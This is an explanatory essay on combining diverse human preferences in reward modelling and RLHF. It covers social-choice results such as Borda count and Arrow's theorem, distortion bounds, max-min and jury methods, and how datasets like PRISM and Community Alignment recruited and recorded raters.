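Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any answer any score. No real project meets these conditions exactly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds, citing Dai and Fleisig, that voters choose from a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write a vast range of answers and changes as developers collect more data. The theorem is therefore a better guide to which way pooling shifts a reward model's scores than to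 what any particular model's scores will be.

Differences between people are only one source of the problem. The proof covers all hidden context, which is Siththaranjan and colleagues' term for anything that influences a choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as a rater's mood or the instructions she was following. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the pooled scores still rank answers by their average value to raters. The ranking can be wrong when some answers divide people more than others, as the joke about drinking does.

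B's victory may be reasonable, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of raters put A last. Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable, which may be what a family wants in its group chat. A developer could defend that choice only if it knew it was making it.

The influence of C is harder to defend, since every rater ranks it below B. Without C, A wins by 60 to 40. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO also follows Borda count, and that its ranking depends on which answers the developer puts into the comparisons, even with unlimited data. Suppose the developer draws both answers in each pair independently from one pool, in which A and B are equally common. A scores highest if C makes up less than a fifth of the pool, and B scores highest if C makes up more, even though the raters' preferences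 are the same in both cases.

To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated people's preferences from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, about one in five, and the top option for 136. Poll options aren't chatbot replies, and the team had to assume a formula for how people choose. Still, the surveys recorded real divisions of opinion, and few people would think of how often each option is compared as a decision about values.

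### When a minority cares more

Rankings also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US government aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot omit the grant. This saves most users a little reading, but a poorer student may never learn how she could afford college.

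An answer's utility is how good it is for a particular person. Suppose omitting the advice has 0.2 more utility for 80% of raters, and including it has 2 more for the other 20%. Including the advice is then better on average by 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.24. But if all raters always pick the answer they prefer, omission wins by 80 to 20.

Now suppose that each rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to her own utilities. People with a gap of 0.2 choose omission only 55% of the time, while those with a gap of 2 choose the advice 88% of the time. Omission's share of the pooled choices is

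0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.46

so the advice wins. People with weak preferences often choose the other answer, and most of their choices cancel out. People with strong preferences choose consistently, so they count for more. The fitted reward gap is about 0.15 in favour of the advice, smaller than the true average of 0.24 but in the right direction.

A developer can therefore learn something about how strongly raters feel from their choices alone, but only if weak preferences make those choices inconsistent. Someone who slightly prefers short answers may choose the short one every time. If the 80% did this, omission would win with about 82% of the choices. Carelessness can also look like indifference. If half of the low-income raters clicked at random, omission would win narrowly.

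Choices reveal even less about very strong feelings. A student with a gap of 4 already picks the advice 98% of the time, so her answers would hardly change if she needed it ten times as much. If the majority's gap were 0.6 instead of 0.2, omitting the advice would win no matter how badly the other 20% needed it.

More data wouldn't solve this. The 54% who chose the advice in the example could also have come from a different population, in which 90% slightly favour the advice, with a gap of 0.39, and 10% are strongly against it, with a gap of 10. In that population, leaving the advice out is better on average by about 0.65. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters always pick their favourites, no method can recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons in every case. Shirali and colleagues extended this result to a broad class of models in which choices are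 partly random.

### What voting theory rules out

Economists have studied the problem of combining rankings for far longer than anyone has trained reward models, in a field called social choice theory. Its best-known result is a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking and also meet these conditions:

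- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Borda count breaks the second condition, since C can change the order of A and B.

Arrow's theorem shows that a developer working from rankings alone has to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions, but it doesn't rule out combining preferences fairly. A developer who could measure everyone's utilities on one scale could rank answers by their average utility, and the theorem wouldn't apply. The theorem also requires the rule to handle every possible pattern of disagreement, and real disagreements may be simpler. If raters differ only over length, and each likes an answer less the further it is from her ideal, majority votes give a consistent order with the middle rater's ideal at the top. A chatbot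 also doesn't need a full ranking, since it can give one good answer or vary its answers.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory to decide whom to ask and how to combine the replies. One way is to test training methods against conditions like Arrow's, which economists call axioms. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge et al., 2024) does this and finds that Bradley–Terry fitting fails some basic ones. Borda count never ranks an answer above one that everybody prefers. But a real reward model can't score each answer freely, because it scores them using features they share. Ge and colleagues show that with this restriction, fitting can violate even a unanimous preference.

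*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* concludes that every training objective of this kind contains a collective decision rule, whether or not its designers chose that rule. This seems right, but it doesn't settle which rule a developer should choose.

### How much a pooled score can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far a trained model can fall short of the best average utility. They compare the two with a ratio called distortion:

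distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility after training

They take the worst case over all populations, so a distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the satisfaction they could have had. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a rater prefers answer x to answer y with probability σ(s(u(x) − u(y))), where s measures how reliably she picks the answer she likes more. If each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

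(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

| s | How often a rater picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.53 |
| 10 | Almost always | 5.00 |

Halving the utilities in the financial-aid example puts them on this scale, with s at 2. In the worst population of that kind, no method could guarantee more than about 76% of the best average. The bound rises as raters become more reliable because it is harder to infer strength of feeling from reliable choices. In the worst cases, which resemble the financial-aid example, a small group greatly values one answer, everyone else slightly prefers all the others, and the numbers balance so that every comparison splits evenly. The comparisons then don't show which answer the small group needs.

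Ordinary reward modelling can do at least twice as badly as this bound when s is large. Developers also limit how far the language model may drift from its starting point, and Gölz and colleagues find that the distortion can then grow exponentially with s. In their example, raters mostly compare two answers with a third that the language model almost never writes. The reward model learns a lot about the third answer but ranks the first two in the wrong order, and those are the only ones the language model will use. Having raters compare answers that the language model often writes would avoid this problem, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how well that works in general.

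An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, does achieve the lowest possible distortion. For each pair of answers, the developer estimates what share of raters prefer one to the other, then looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. For the hangover message, without a limit on drift, that mixture is always A, because A beats both alternatives. For the student, the method picks whichever answer wins the pooled comparisons. Because it follows the majority, it favours the 60% who like jokes about drinking, and helps low-income students only if the majority's choices are erratic enough. The distortion guarantee applies to the average, so a minority can still do badly.

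Gölz and colleagues and Shirali and colleagues both treat average utility as the target. Shirali and colleagues also ask what a developer would need to know about its raters to reach that target. Linking just two comparisons by the same person allows an approximate correction to DPO. Having one person of each type judge the same pair allows an exact correction, which uses only the pairs on which they all agree.

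The financial-aid example shows why the exact correction works. Suppose a developer shows the two answers to groups of five people, each with four from the majority and one low-income student. All five choose the advice in about 3.6% of these groups, and all five choose omission in about 1.1%. The ratio is 3.32, its logarithm is 1.2, and a fifth of that is 0.24, exactly the average gap in utility. But the developer has to discard the groups that disagree, which are more than 95% of the total. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types of user, no exact method of this direct kind can use the disagreements.

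They tested the idea on three simulated types of user who differed only in the response length they preferred. A reward model trained on unanimous choices agreed with the average of the three types in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. To get enough data, they redrew the simulated users' choices until all three agreed, which nobody could do with real raters. As a more practical method, they suggest fitting a reward model to each type, averaging the models' scores and relabeling the data with those averages. This uses every comparison, but the developer has to train and store a model for each type.

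### Raters who answer strategically

All these calculations assume that raters report their true preferences, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count can give them a reason to misreport. In the hangover example, supporters of A can help it by pretending to like B least. If a third of them choose C over B whenever they compare the two, B's average win rate falls from 0.7 to 0.6, level with A's, and A wins if a few more do the same.

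Raters can also exaggerate. The well-off students' weak preference counted for little because they chose inconsistently. If they learned how the developer used their choices, they could pick omission every time and win with 82%. Inferring how strongly raters feel from how consistently they choose therefore works best when they don't know about it or don't care.

Switching to another rule doesn't remove the incentive to lie. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any rule that uses no chance and can produce three or more outcomes can be manipulated, unless one person always decides. How much this matters depends on who the raters are. A contractor who earns about a dollar per judgement has little to gain from lying about headache jokes, and she would need to know what other raters think. Campaigners who want to change how a popular chatbot discusses an election have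 more to gain and can coordinate.

### Keeping the spread of opinion

One remedy replaces the single score with a range of scores, so that the reward model records that an answer is divisive. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' simplest version, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a spread τ, and training minimises

penalty = −ln Φ((μ(chosen) − μ(rejected)) / √(τ(chosen)² + τ(rejected)²))

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. A larger spread makes the predicted choice less certain. A second version gives the probability of each of ten evenly spaced scores. The developer can then reward each answer according to a low point in its range, such as the score that it has only a 1% chance of falling below. This method penalises answers that some raters may strongly dislike.

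Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, some of which favor helpful replies and others harmless ones. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply higher in 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
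| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, low score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, low score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using the low score, since both new models did worse than the ordinary one when judged by their averages. It came with a loss of about two percentage points of accuracy on helpfulness. The method takes little extra computation, because it adds only a few outputs to the reward model, and it needs no record of who made each comparison. But the conflict in this test was between two sets of instructions. To make that conflict harder to spot, the team had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel half of the data using the opposite instruction. The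 test is therefore weak evidence of how well the method detects differences in people's values, and the team did not go on to train a chatbot with the reward model.

Choosing the answer whose worst score is highest gives something like a veto to people who object strongly. Suppose an answer is worth 2 to people who rank it first, 1 to those who rank it second and 0 to those who rank it last. The worst score is 0 for A and C and 1 for B, so B wins. In the financial-aid example, if scores within each group average zero, the worst score is −1 for omission and −0.1 for the advice, so the advice wins, as the low-income students prefer. This assumes that the method has recovered each group's range of scores correctly, which it could not do from one pair of answers. The rule would also tend to choose bland replies on any subject where a few people object strongly to anything else.

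Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, ask raters for more than a comparison. Each rater puts an answer into one of six categories, and the reward model predicts the share of people who would choose each category. Its reward is the average of these values:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | −1 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | −1.5 |
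| Not helpful | −1 | −3 |

The training penalty depends on how far a wrong prediction is from the truth. Suppose 90% of people find an answer helpful and harmless and 10% find it neutral and harmless. Predicting that the 10% would find it unhelpful gives a penalty of 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, while predicting that they would find it both unhelpful and harmful gives 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. The usual penalty for classifying text would be the same for both mistakes. The extra computing grows quickly with the number of categories but is small for six.

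The value judgement in this method is explicit in its table of rewards. One person who finds an answer unhelpful and harmful cancels out three who find it helpful and harmless. If well-off students call omission helpful and the advice neutral, while low-income students call omission unhelpful and the advice helpful, both answers score 0.6. If the low-income students also called omission harmful, omission's score would drop to 0.2 and the advice would win. For the hangover message, if raters call their first choice helpful, their second neutral and their third unhelpful, B wins with 0.7 to A's 0.2. Li and colleagues used a commercial language model to imitate raters with various personalities, so they have not shown that real people would use the categories as intended.

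### Protecting the worst-served group

Averages can hide a group that does badly. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, sorts raters into groups and fits a reward model to each. It then trains the language model to make the worst-off group's result as good as possible:

maximise the smallest value, over all groups g, of (average r_g − β × drift)

Here r_g is the reward for group g, and the last term is the usual drift penalty. A group with 1% of users counts as much as a group with 99%.

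In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that this protection weakens when the worst-served group is small. They repeated an experiment with film reviews in which a majority liked positive reviews and a minority liked concise ones. The minority did nearly as well as the majority only when it supplied about 20% of the data. With a smaller share, the minority's own reward model was too inaccurate.

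Their remedy learns a set of features from everyone's comparisons and then a few weights for each group, much as personalised reward models do for each user. They report win rates up to 20% better than MaxMin-RLHF's on tasks that included dialogue and mathematical reasoning. Both methods need to know or guess each rater's group. Groups that are hard to tell apart can also require a lot of data. Halving the difference between groups, as Mukherjee and colleagues measure it, can multiply the additional comparisons needed by 16.

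Shirali and colleagues' analysis reveals another problem that more data can't solve. Comparisons fix the gaps between a group's scores but not their level, and max-min depends on the level to identify which group is worse off. The table shows three sets of scores that fit the financial-aid comparisons equally well, and how often max-min would include the advice under each if there were no penalty for drift.

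| Majority's scores (omit, include) | Low-income students' scores (omit, include) | How often the advice appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0 | 0, 2 | 9% |
| 0.1, −0.1 | −1, 1 | 50% |
| 0.2, 0 | −5, −3 | 100% |

In the first row, the majority can never score above 0.2, so max-min treats it as the worse-off group and mostly leaves the advice out. A developer who wants to protect poorer students therefore needs information from outside the comparisons, such as what students lose if they miss a grant, to judge who is worse off. For the hangover message, if each person's first, second and third choices score 2, 1 and 0, max-min produces B two thirds of the time and A one third, which gives both groups an average of 1.33.

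Shirali and colleagues conclude that a weighted average is the only kind of aggregation that avoids this dependence, and that equal weights are the natural choice. But they accept that how to set the weights is a social and political question, and that policymakers might give disadvantaged people more weight.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) compare each group's result with the best that any single mixture of answers could give that group. Their algorithm learns from one comparison per person and can give different answers to members of different groups. They tested it on comparisons simulated from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The table shows the average distortion for whichever of six overlapping groups did worst.

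| Method | Distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Different mixtures for different groups | 1.08 |
| Each coffee equally often, ignoring all feedback | 1.12 |
| Same algorithm, one mixture for everyone | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

Both methods that learned one mixture for everybody raised average satisfaction, but they left the worst-served group worse off than if the developer had ignored everyone's preferences. Brodkey and colleagues call the study exploratory, and they chose the groups partly by judgement. The result also depends on every option being tolerable. They repeated the test using a language model's ratings of six answers to why the sky is blue, two of them wrong. In that test, choosing at random gave a distortion of 1.74, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.07 for their own method.

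In the financial-aid example, the approach could give the advice to low-income students and omit it for everyone else, if the developer knew which students were low-income. It could also give each camp its own hangover joke. It favours people in the groups the developer has listed and offers no separate protection to anyone else.

### Choosing a jury

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the developer say whose judgement should count. A model first learns to predict how each rater would judge a text, using her past ratings and the groups she belongs to. The developer then specifies a jury, for instance twelve people of whom half are women, and the model fills the seats with raters from the dataset and predicts their judgements. If f(x, j) is the predicted rating of answer x by juror j, one possible verdict is the average over n jurors:

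verdict = (f(x, 1) + f(x, 2) + … + f(x, n)) / n

The developer makes a value judgement in choosing the jury and how its members decide. A jury of ten that mirrors the students in the financial-aid example has eight from the majority and two with low incomes. If they vote, leaving out the advice wins by eight to two. If the model averages their utilities, including the advice wins by 0.24. If the developer gives low-income students six of the ten seats, including it wins under either method. For the hangover message, a jury that mirrors the raters would choose A over B by six votes to four, and a jury with more people who avoid jokes about alcohol would choose B.

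Jury learning depends on predicting individual ratings accurately. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) tested how closely jury learning and several other models predicted these ratings in five datasets, on subjects such as politeness and offensiveness. Jury learning often came second to their own model, but it did much worse on the largest dataset, 107,620 comments rated for toxicity. Only 40% of raters in that dataset appeared in both the training and test data, compared with 85 to 92% in the others. Perhaps jury learning relies on having earlier ratings from the people whose ratings it predicts, although the toxicity data differed in other ways too.

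A developer also has to record who gave each rating and which groups they belong to. It could announce its jury in advance, which would make its choice of values easy to see, or try several juries and publish the one that gave the verdict it wanted. The raters would have no way to object, because the jurors are predictions based on their past ratings. The raters also couldn't hear evidence and change their minds before the verdict, as citizens on a panel chosen by lot can.

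## How to collect feedback from varied raters

Aggregation methods such as votes, juries and Borda counts can only combine the judgements a developer has collected. They can't supply opinions that are missing because the wrong people judged the answers or because the answers were all very similar.

### Deciding what raters are for

Coyne argues that a developer should first choose a role for its raters, because the role affects whom to recruit, what to ask, how to check the replies and how to combine them.

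| Raters' role | Whom to choose | What to ask | Is agreement a good check? | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the developer's judgement | People likely to judge as the developer would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Yes, with the developer or each other | Usually one verdict |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Yes, with each other | Usually one verdict |
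| Give evidence about a community | A cross-section, or people who know its views well | Would most people find this offensive? | No | The share who say yes |
| Decide for the public | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to write this? | No | Whatever is fairest |

Pharmacists judging a dose should agree, so frequent disagreement suggests that some of them are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and they make mistakes independently, a majority of five is right 94% of the time, and the developer loses little by recording only the majority's answer. People judging whether a joke would offend their community have no reason to agree. The developer wants to know how their opinions divide, and recording a 70 to 30 split as "yes" discards that information.

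Coyne leaves the voting rule open when raters decide for the public. He treats majority rule as a starting point and notes that people can accept it more easily when they vote on many questions, since those who lose one vote may win another. He would also consider giving small minorities extra influence. This makes sense when raters speak for a community or the public, but probably not when they apply company policy.

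Vague instructions mix these roles. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could apply the company's idea of harm, her own or her community's. Raters who read the instruction differently are answering different questions, which he suggests may partly explain why they so often disagree.

### Separate pipelines for separate qualities

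Coyne mainly recommends giving each quality its own pipeline, with its own raters, questions and checks, rather than asking one group of raters for one overall judgement. For the hangover message, separate groups would judge the dose, the joke and the tone. A representative panel would settle political disputes, such as the one about the 2020 US election.

Coyne accepts that this takes more computing than current practice and that at some point adding another pipeline will not be worth the expense. It also takes more people. At Lambert's price of about a dollar a judgement, judging a pair of answers on four qualities would cost about four dollars instead of one, and pharmacists charge more than ordinary raters. A developer can save money by sending each answer only to the raters it needs, since most answers contain neither a dose nor a political dispute. The extra expense may also produce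 a better model, since Coyne cites a 2024 study in which ratings of separate aspects worked better than overall ratings.

Combining the results is harder, because someone has to decide how much a funnier joke counts against a clearer warning. Coyne doesn't offer a formula, but replies that an ordinary reward model already weighs these qualities against each other without anyone having chosen the weights. A developer can also ask whether its own judgement, outside evidence or a public panel should set the weights. For some qualities a strict rule is better than a weight, since a response that recommends a dangerous dose shouldn't be able to make up for it by being funny.

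### A diverse pool or a representative one

Once a developer knows what it is asking, it can choose which population to ask. A company might ask its users about tone, but not about harm to non-users such as the landlord's tenant. The developer must then decide whether the pool of raters should match that population's make-up or represent its different groups more equally.

Coyne recommends a representative pool for finding out what a community thinks and for making decisions on the public's behalf. He thinks diversity matters more for finding out what harm an answer could do, because people in different situations notice different harms. Suppose one person in 100 would spot a problem with a piece of travel advice, perhaps because she uses a wheelchair. A random pool of 50 people would have about a 60% chance of including nobody who would spot it. A developer looking for such problems should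 deliberately recruit people like her, and a warning from just one of them may be enough.

A developer can still use a diverse pool to estimate what the whole population prefers by correcting for the pool's make-up. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a population, and the developer recruits 50 people from the minority and 50 from the majority. If 70% of the majority and 20% of the minority prefer answer A, then only 45% of the pool prefers A. Weighting each group by its share of the population gives 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65%, so A is the more popular answer. The weighted estimate is only about as precise as one from 61 randomly chosen people, but the developer hears from 50 members of the minority instead of the roughly ten in a representative pool of 100.

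Most early projects collected feedback from small pools of raters. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers, 50 of which used human feedback to train large language models. Most relied on fewer than 100 people, who were overwhelmingly English-speaking crowdworkers in the United States, aged 25 to 34 and with master's degrees. In one project, five people supplied half the feedback. Only nine of the 50 papers documented their raters well, so nobody could correct the other samples afterwards, even roughly.

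### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to recruit more varied raters for PRISM, the source of much of the evidence in earlier sections. As they describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the online research platform Prolific in late 2023. For depth, they recruited about 300 people each in the UK and the US, matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. For breadth, they ran separate studies in 33 other countries, with quotas that gave the world's regions similar numbers and balanced men and women where possible. All the participants spoke English, and the full sample still leaned towards White, Western and educated people.

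Participants first completed a survey about their background, their values and how they thought a language model should behave. Each then held six conversations. Two could be about anything, two had to be about something important to the participant, and two had to be about something people in her community or country would disagree on. Up to four models answered her opening message, and she scored each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The screen hid the number so she wouldn't try to match earlier scores. The highest-scoring model continued the conversation and offered two replies at each turn. At the end, she rated her reasons for choosing that model and described what an ideal conversation would have been like.

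The dataset contains 68,371 scored replies from 21 models, each linked to a participant's coded identity and profile. People discussed abortion, religion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict more often when asked to talk about values or controversial topics, so the instructions worked as intended. Participants' identities had some effect on what they discussed, but people from different backgrounds often raised the same subjects. For instance, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked some version of the question "Does God exist?"

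Kirk and colleagues then ranked the models by how often each beat the others. The ranking depended on who took part. Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the US than in the full sample. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven in Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject. One model did well on controversial topics but poorly in unguided conversations, and another did the reverse. With random samples of 100 people, the ten best models were nearly tied. The regional groups were much smaller than the full sample, so chance could account for some of their differences.

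A second experiment tested what happens when one group chooses for another. The researchers drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the US sample, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and checked how other people had rated that model. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that served the population badly. All-male groups picked models that served the population worse than those picked by groups drawn from everyone.

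Groups of 100 White participants picked models that served the US sample slightly better on average than those picked by representative groups, but served non-White participants worse. A developer that looked only at average satisfaction would therefore have preferred the less representative pool. No choice satisfied everyone, and even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared beside three others. The team drew the groups from the same sample whose satisfaction it measured, so larger groups had some advantage because they were partly choosing for themselves.

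### Answers different enough to choose between

Raters can reveal their different preferences only if the replies they choose from differ in relevant ways. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Meta, gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, a religious rater will pick the best of them, and her choice will look much like everyone else's.

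To find out how common this is, the team had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday requests and selected replies that expressed contrasting values. The replies mainly contrasted secular with traditional values, and self-expression with economic and physical security, two contrasts taken from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. People's choices varied widely within every country. The English replies of 21 language models clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

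Developers usually get candidate answers by running a model several times with some randomness. On average, only 15% of sets of four such answers included a traditional one. When researchers instead asked the model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", 60% of sets did. The share of sets with an answer that stressed security rose from 30% to 53%. The researchers call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely.

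They then tested whether more varied answers would help a model learn a particular set of values. They paired PRISM's opening messages with three sets of candidate answers. GPT-4o acted as the rater and always picked the answer closest to a chosen value. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged a small Llama model better on that value after DPO training than before it. A score of 50% means training made no difference on that value.

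| Value to learn | Answers from one model | PRISM's answers from 21 models | One model asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Security | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Adding one instruction improved the results, while collecting answers from 21 models barely helped. The diverse answers gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, model and training method. This is good evidence about the answers, since GPT-4o judged all three sets in the same way. It is weaker evidence about people, because no human made these choices and GPT-4o picked the intended value only about 80 to 85% of the time on examples the researchers had labelled by hand.

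The right kind of variety depends on what the developer is studying. A developer studying tone should ask for different tones, because asking for diverse values won't produce one joke with emojis and one without. Adding unusual answers can also change which of the others gets the highest score, as joke C did under Borda count. It is safer for the developer to record how they produced each set of answers and to include some that the model would normally write.

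### Community Alignment

Meta's team applied these lessons to Community Alignment, a public dataset it collected in two rounds in 2025. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same five countries, and about two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, raters chose among three deliberately different answers and one ordinary answer. Half of the raters completed at least 26 conversations, while a typical PRISM participant completed six. The larger number of conversations per rater makes the data more useful for studying individual preferences.

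Raters wrote some of the prompts. Llama wrote others, which professionals translated and many raters then judged. As a result, 2,582 prompts have judgements from at least ten people, compared with one rater per prompt in PRISM, and researchers can see directly how opinion on them divides. However, Zhang and colleagues told Llama to avoid politics, physical and mental health, and human rights when it wrote the shared prompts, an instruction that would have excluded the question about ibuprofen. The dataset therefore has the best evidence of disagreement on subjects like travel and product recommendations, and less on the subjects for which Coyne would convene a panel.

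The team also asked its data vendor for a pool of raters that matched generative AI users in each country, rather than the general public, but the raters who joined differed considerably from that target. In response, the team extracted a balanced subset of 2,215 people, matched on age, gender and ethnicity. Any developer that plans quotas should expect a similar mismatch and recruit extra people from the groups that are hardest to find.

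### How many people should judge each answer

InstructGPT and PRISM both relied mostly on one rater per item. When people are divided on a question, one rater's choice is a poor guide to what most people want. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and raters are drawn at random from the whole population. The table shows how often the majority of a group of raters would choose B.

| Raters | Majority picks B |
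|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 101 | 2% |

When people are almost evenly split between responses A and B, a majority vote of five raters is hardly better than a single rater at identifying which response most people prefer. If 90% of people preferred A, a majority of five randomly chosen raters would pick B less than 1% of the time. A developer can therefore start with a few raters per comparison and add more only when those raters disagree.

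The same figures apply to a factual question that laypeople answer correctly 60% of the time. A majority of 25 such people would be wrong 15% of the time, more often than a single pharmacist who is wrong 10% of the time. It is often better to find one qualified person than to add unqualified ones when the question is factual, but not when it is a matter of taste, because no one's expertise can stand in for other people's preferences.

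A developer with a fixed budget also has to choose between more raters per pair of answers and more pairs. With 10,000 judgements, it could collect one for each of 10,000 pairs, or have 25 people judge each of 400 pairs. More pairs are usually better for training, because a reward model learns from what similar pairs have in common. If 60% of people prefer the shorter answer in 1,000 similar pairs, one judgement per pair is enough to estimate that share to within about three percentage points. Those judgements will also cover far more subjects than 1,000 judgements of one pair.

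With only one judgement per pair, a 60% preference for shorter answers is ambiguous. Raters might split 60 to 40 on every pair, or they might all prefer the shorter answer in 60% of pairs and the longer one in the rest. The first case might call for personalisation, while the second calls for a better reward model. Two raters per pair are enough to tell these cases apart, because they would agree 52% of the time in the first case and always in the second.

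It makes sense to spend most of the budget on pairs judged by one rater, some on pairs judged by two, and a small part on a test set with 25 or more raters per pair. The error bound for personalised reward models suggests using many raters within each part, as long as each rater makes enough comparisons to reveal their tastes.

### Asking the question

A rater's answer can depend on whether a developer asks what she prefers, what her community would accept, or what the system should be allowed to say. She might laugh at a joke about drinking, know that most people in her town would dislike it, and still think a chatbot should be free to write it. Meta told its raters to rely only on their own opinion and ignore what they thought the company or others might value. That instruction was right for studying personal preferences but would have been wrong for applying a policy.

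Some raters are instructed to imagine themselves in someone else's position. Kirk and colleagues warn in the 2023 survey that a rater may have a biased idea of how another person's values apply. A developer should ask the people concerned if it can reach them. Otherwise, it should at least specify them in the question, because raters asked only "Is this a good summary?" must each decide whom the summary should be good for.

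Translating the prompts solves only part of the language problem. Meta's raters read prompts and answers in Hindi, Portuguese, Italian or French, but they read the task instructions and wrote their explanations in English. The vendor therefore screened them for some knowledge of English. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not represent places where people speak no English. Hiring people to check work in each language would cost more but would remove the English requirement.

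A developer must also choose between comparisons and ratings. PRISM used ratings because researchers can turn scores into rankings but can't turn rankings back into scores, and because scores show how much better one answer seemed. But people use scales differently. Suppose one rater gives A 58 and B 50, while another gives A 35 and B 80. On average, B leads by 18.5 points. But if the first rater's scores typically vary by 4 points and the second's by 30, dividing each rater's gap by their typical variation gives A a lead of 2 from the first rater and B a lead of 1.5 from the second, which puts A slightly ahead.

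Rescaling everyone's scores this way can remove a real difference, since the second rater may really care more. The simplest compromise is to ask for a comparison, then ask how strong the preference is, and keep both replies. Raters also need a way to reject both answers. The 2023 survey found that most projects didn't give them one, which is a particular problem when both answers are harmful.

Gehrmann supports his call for feedback from diverse sources by citing Metz and colleagues (2025), whose subject is different types of feedback, so he may have had more than different people in mind. Raters can do much more than compare:

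- Marks for separate qualities show whether an answer won because of its dose or its emojis.
- Written comments give reasons that the developer didn't think to ask about. Meta collected them for 44% of comparisons.
- Edits and model answers show what a rater wanted when none of the options provided it.
- Attempts to provoke bad replies reveal failures that ordinary conversations might miss.

Each takes a rater longer than a click, and comments are hard to turn into a score. They are most useful on a sample of items, to find out what the quicker comparisons are measuring.

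### Keeping dissent and removing carelessness

A developer should store every judgement separately, with a code identifying the rater, as both PRISM and Community Alignment do. Without those codes, nobody could have reweighted PRISM's raters by lottery or tried to fit personal rewards to them. If a developer keeps only majority verdicts, it can't recover the minority's preferences later.

Keeping individual records creates a privacy risk because a detailed profile can identify a rater. The PRISM team obtained consent, replaced names with codes, searched for personal details and forbade users of the data to identify participants, but it warns that risks remain. A developer can reduce them further by storing profiles separately from conversations and releasing only age ranges and broad regions.

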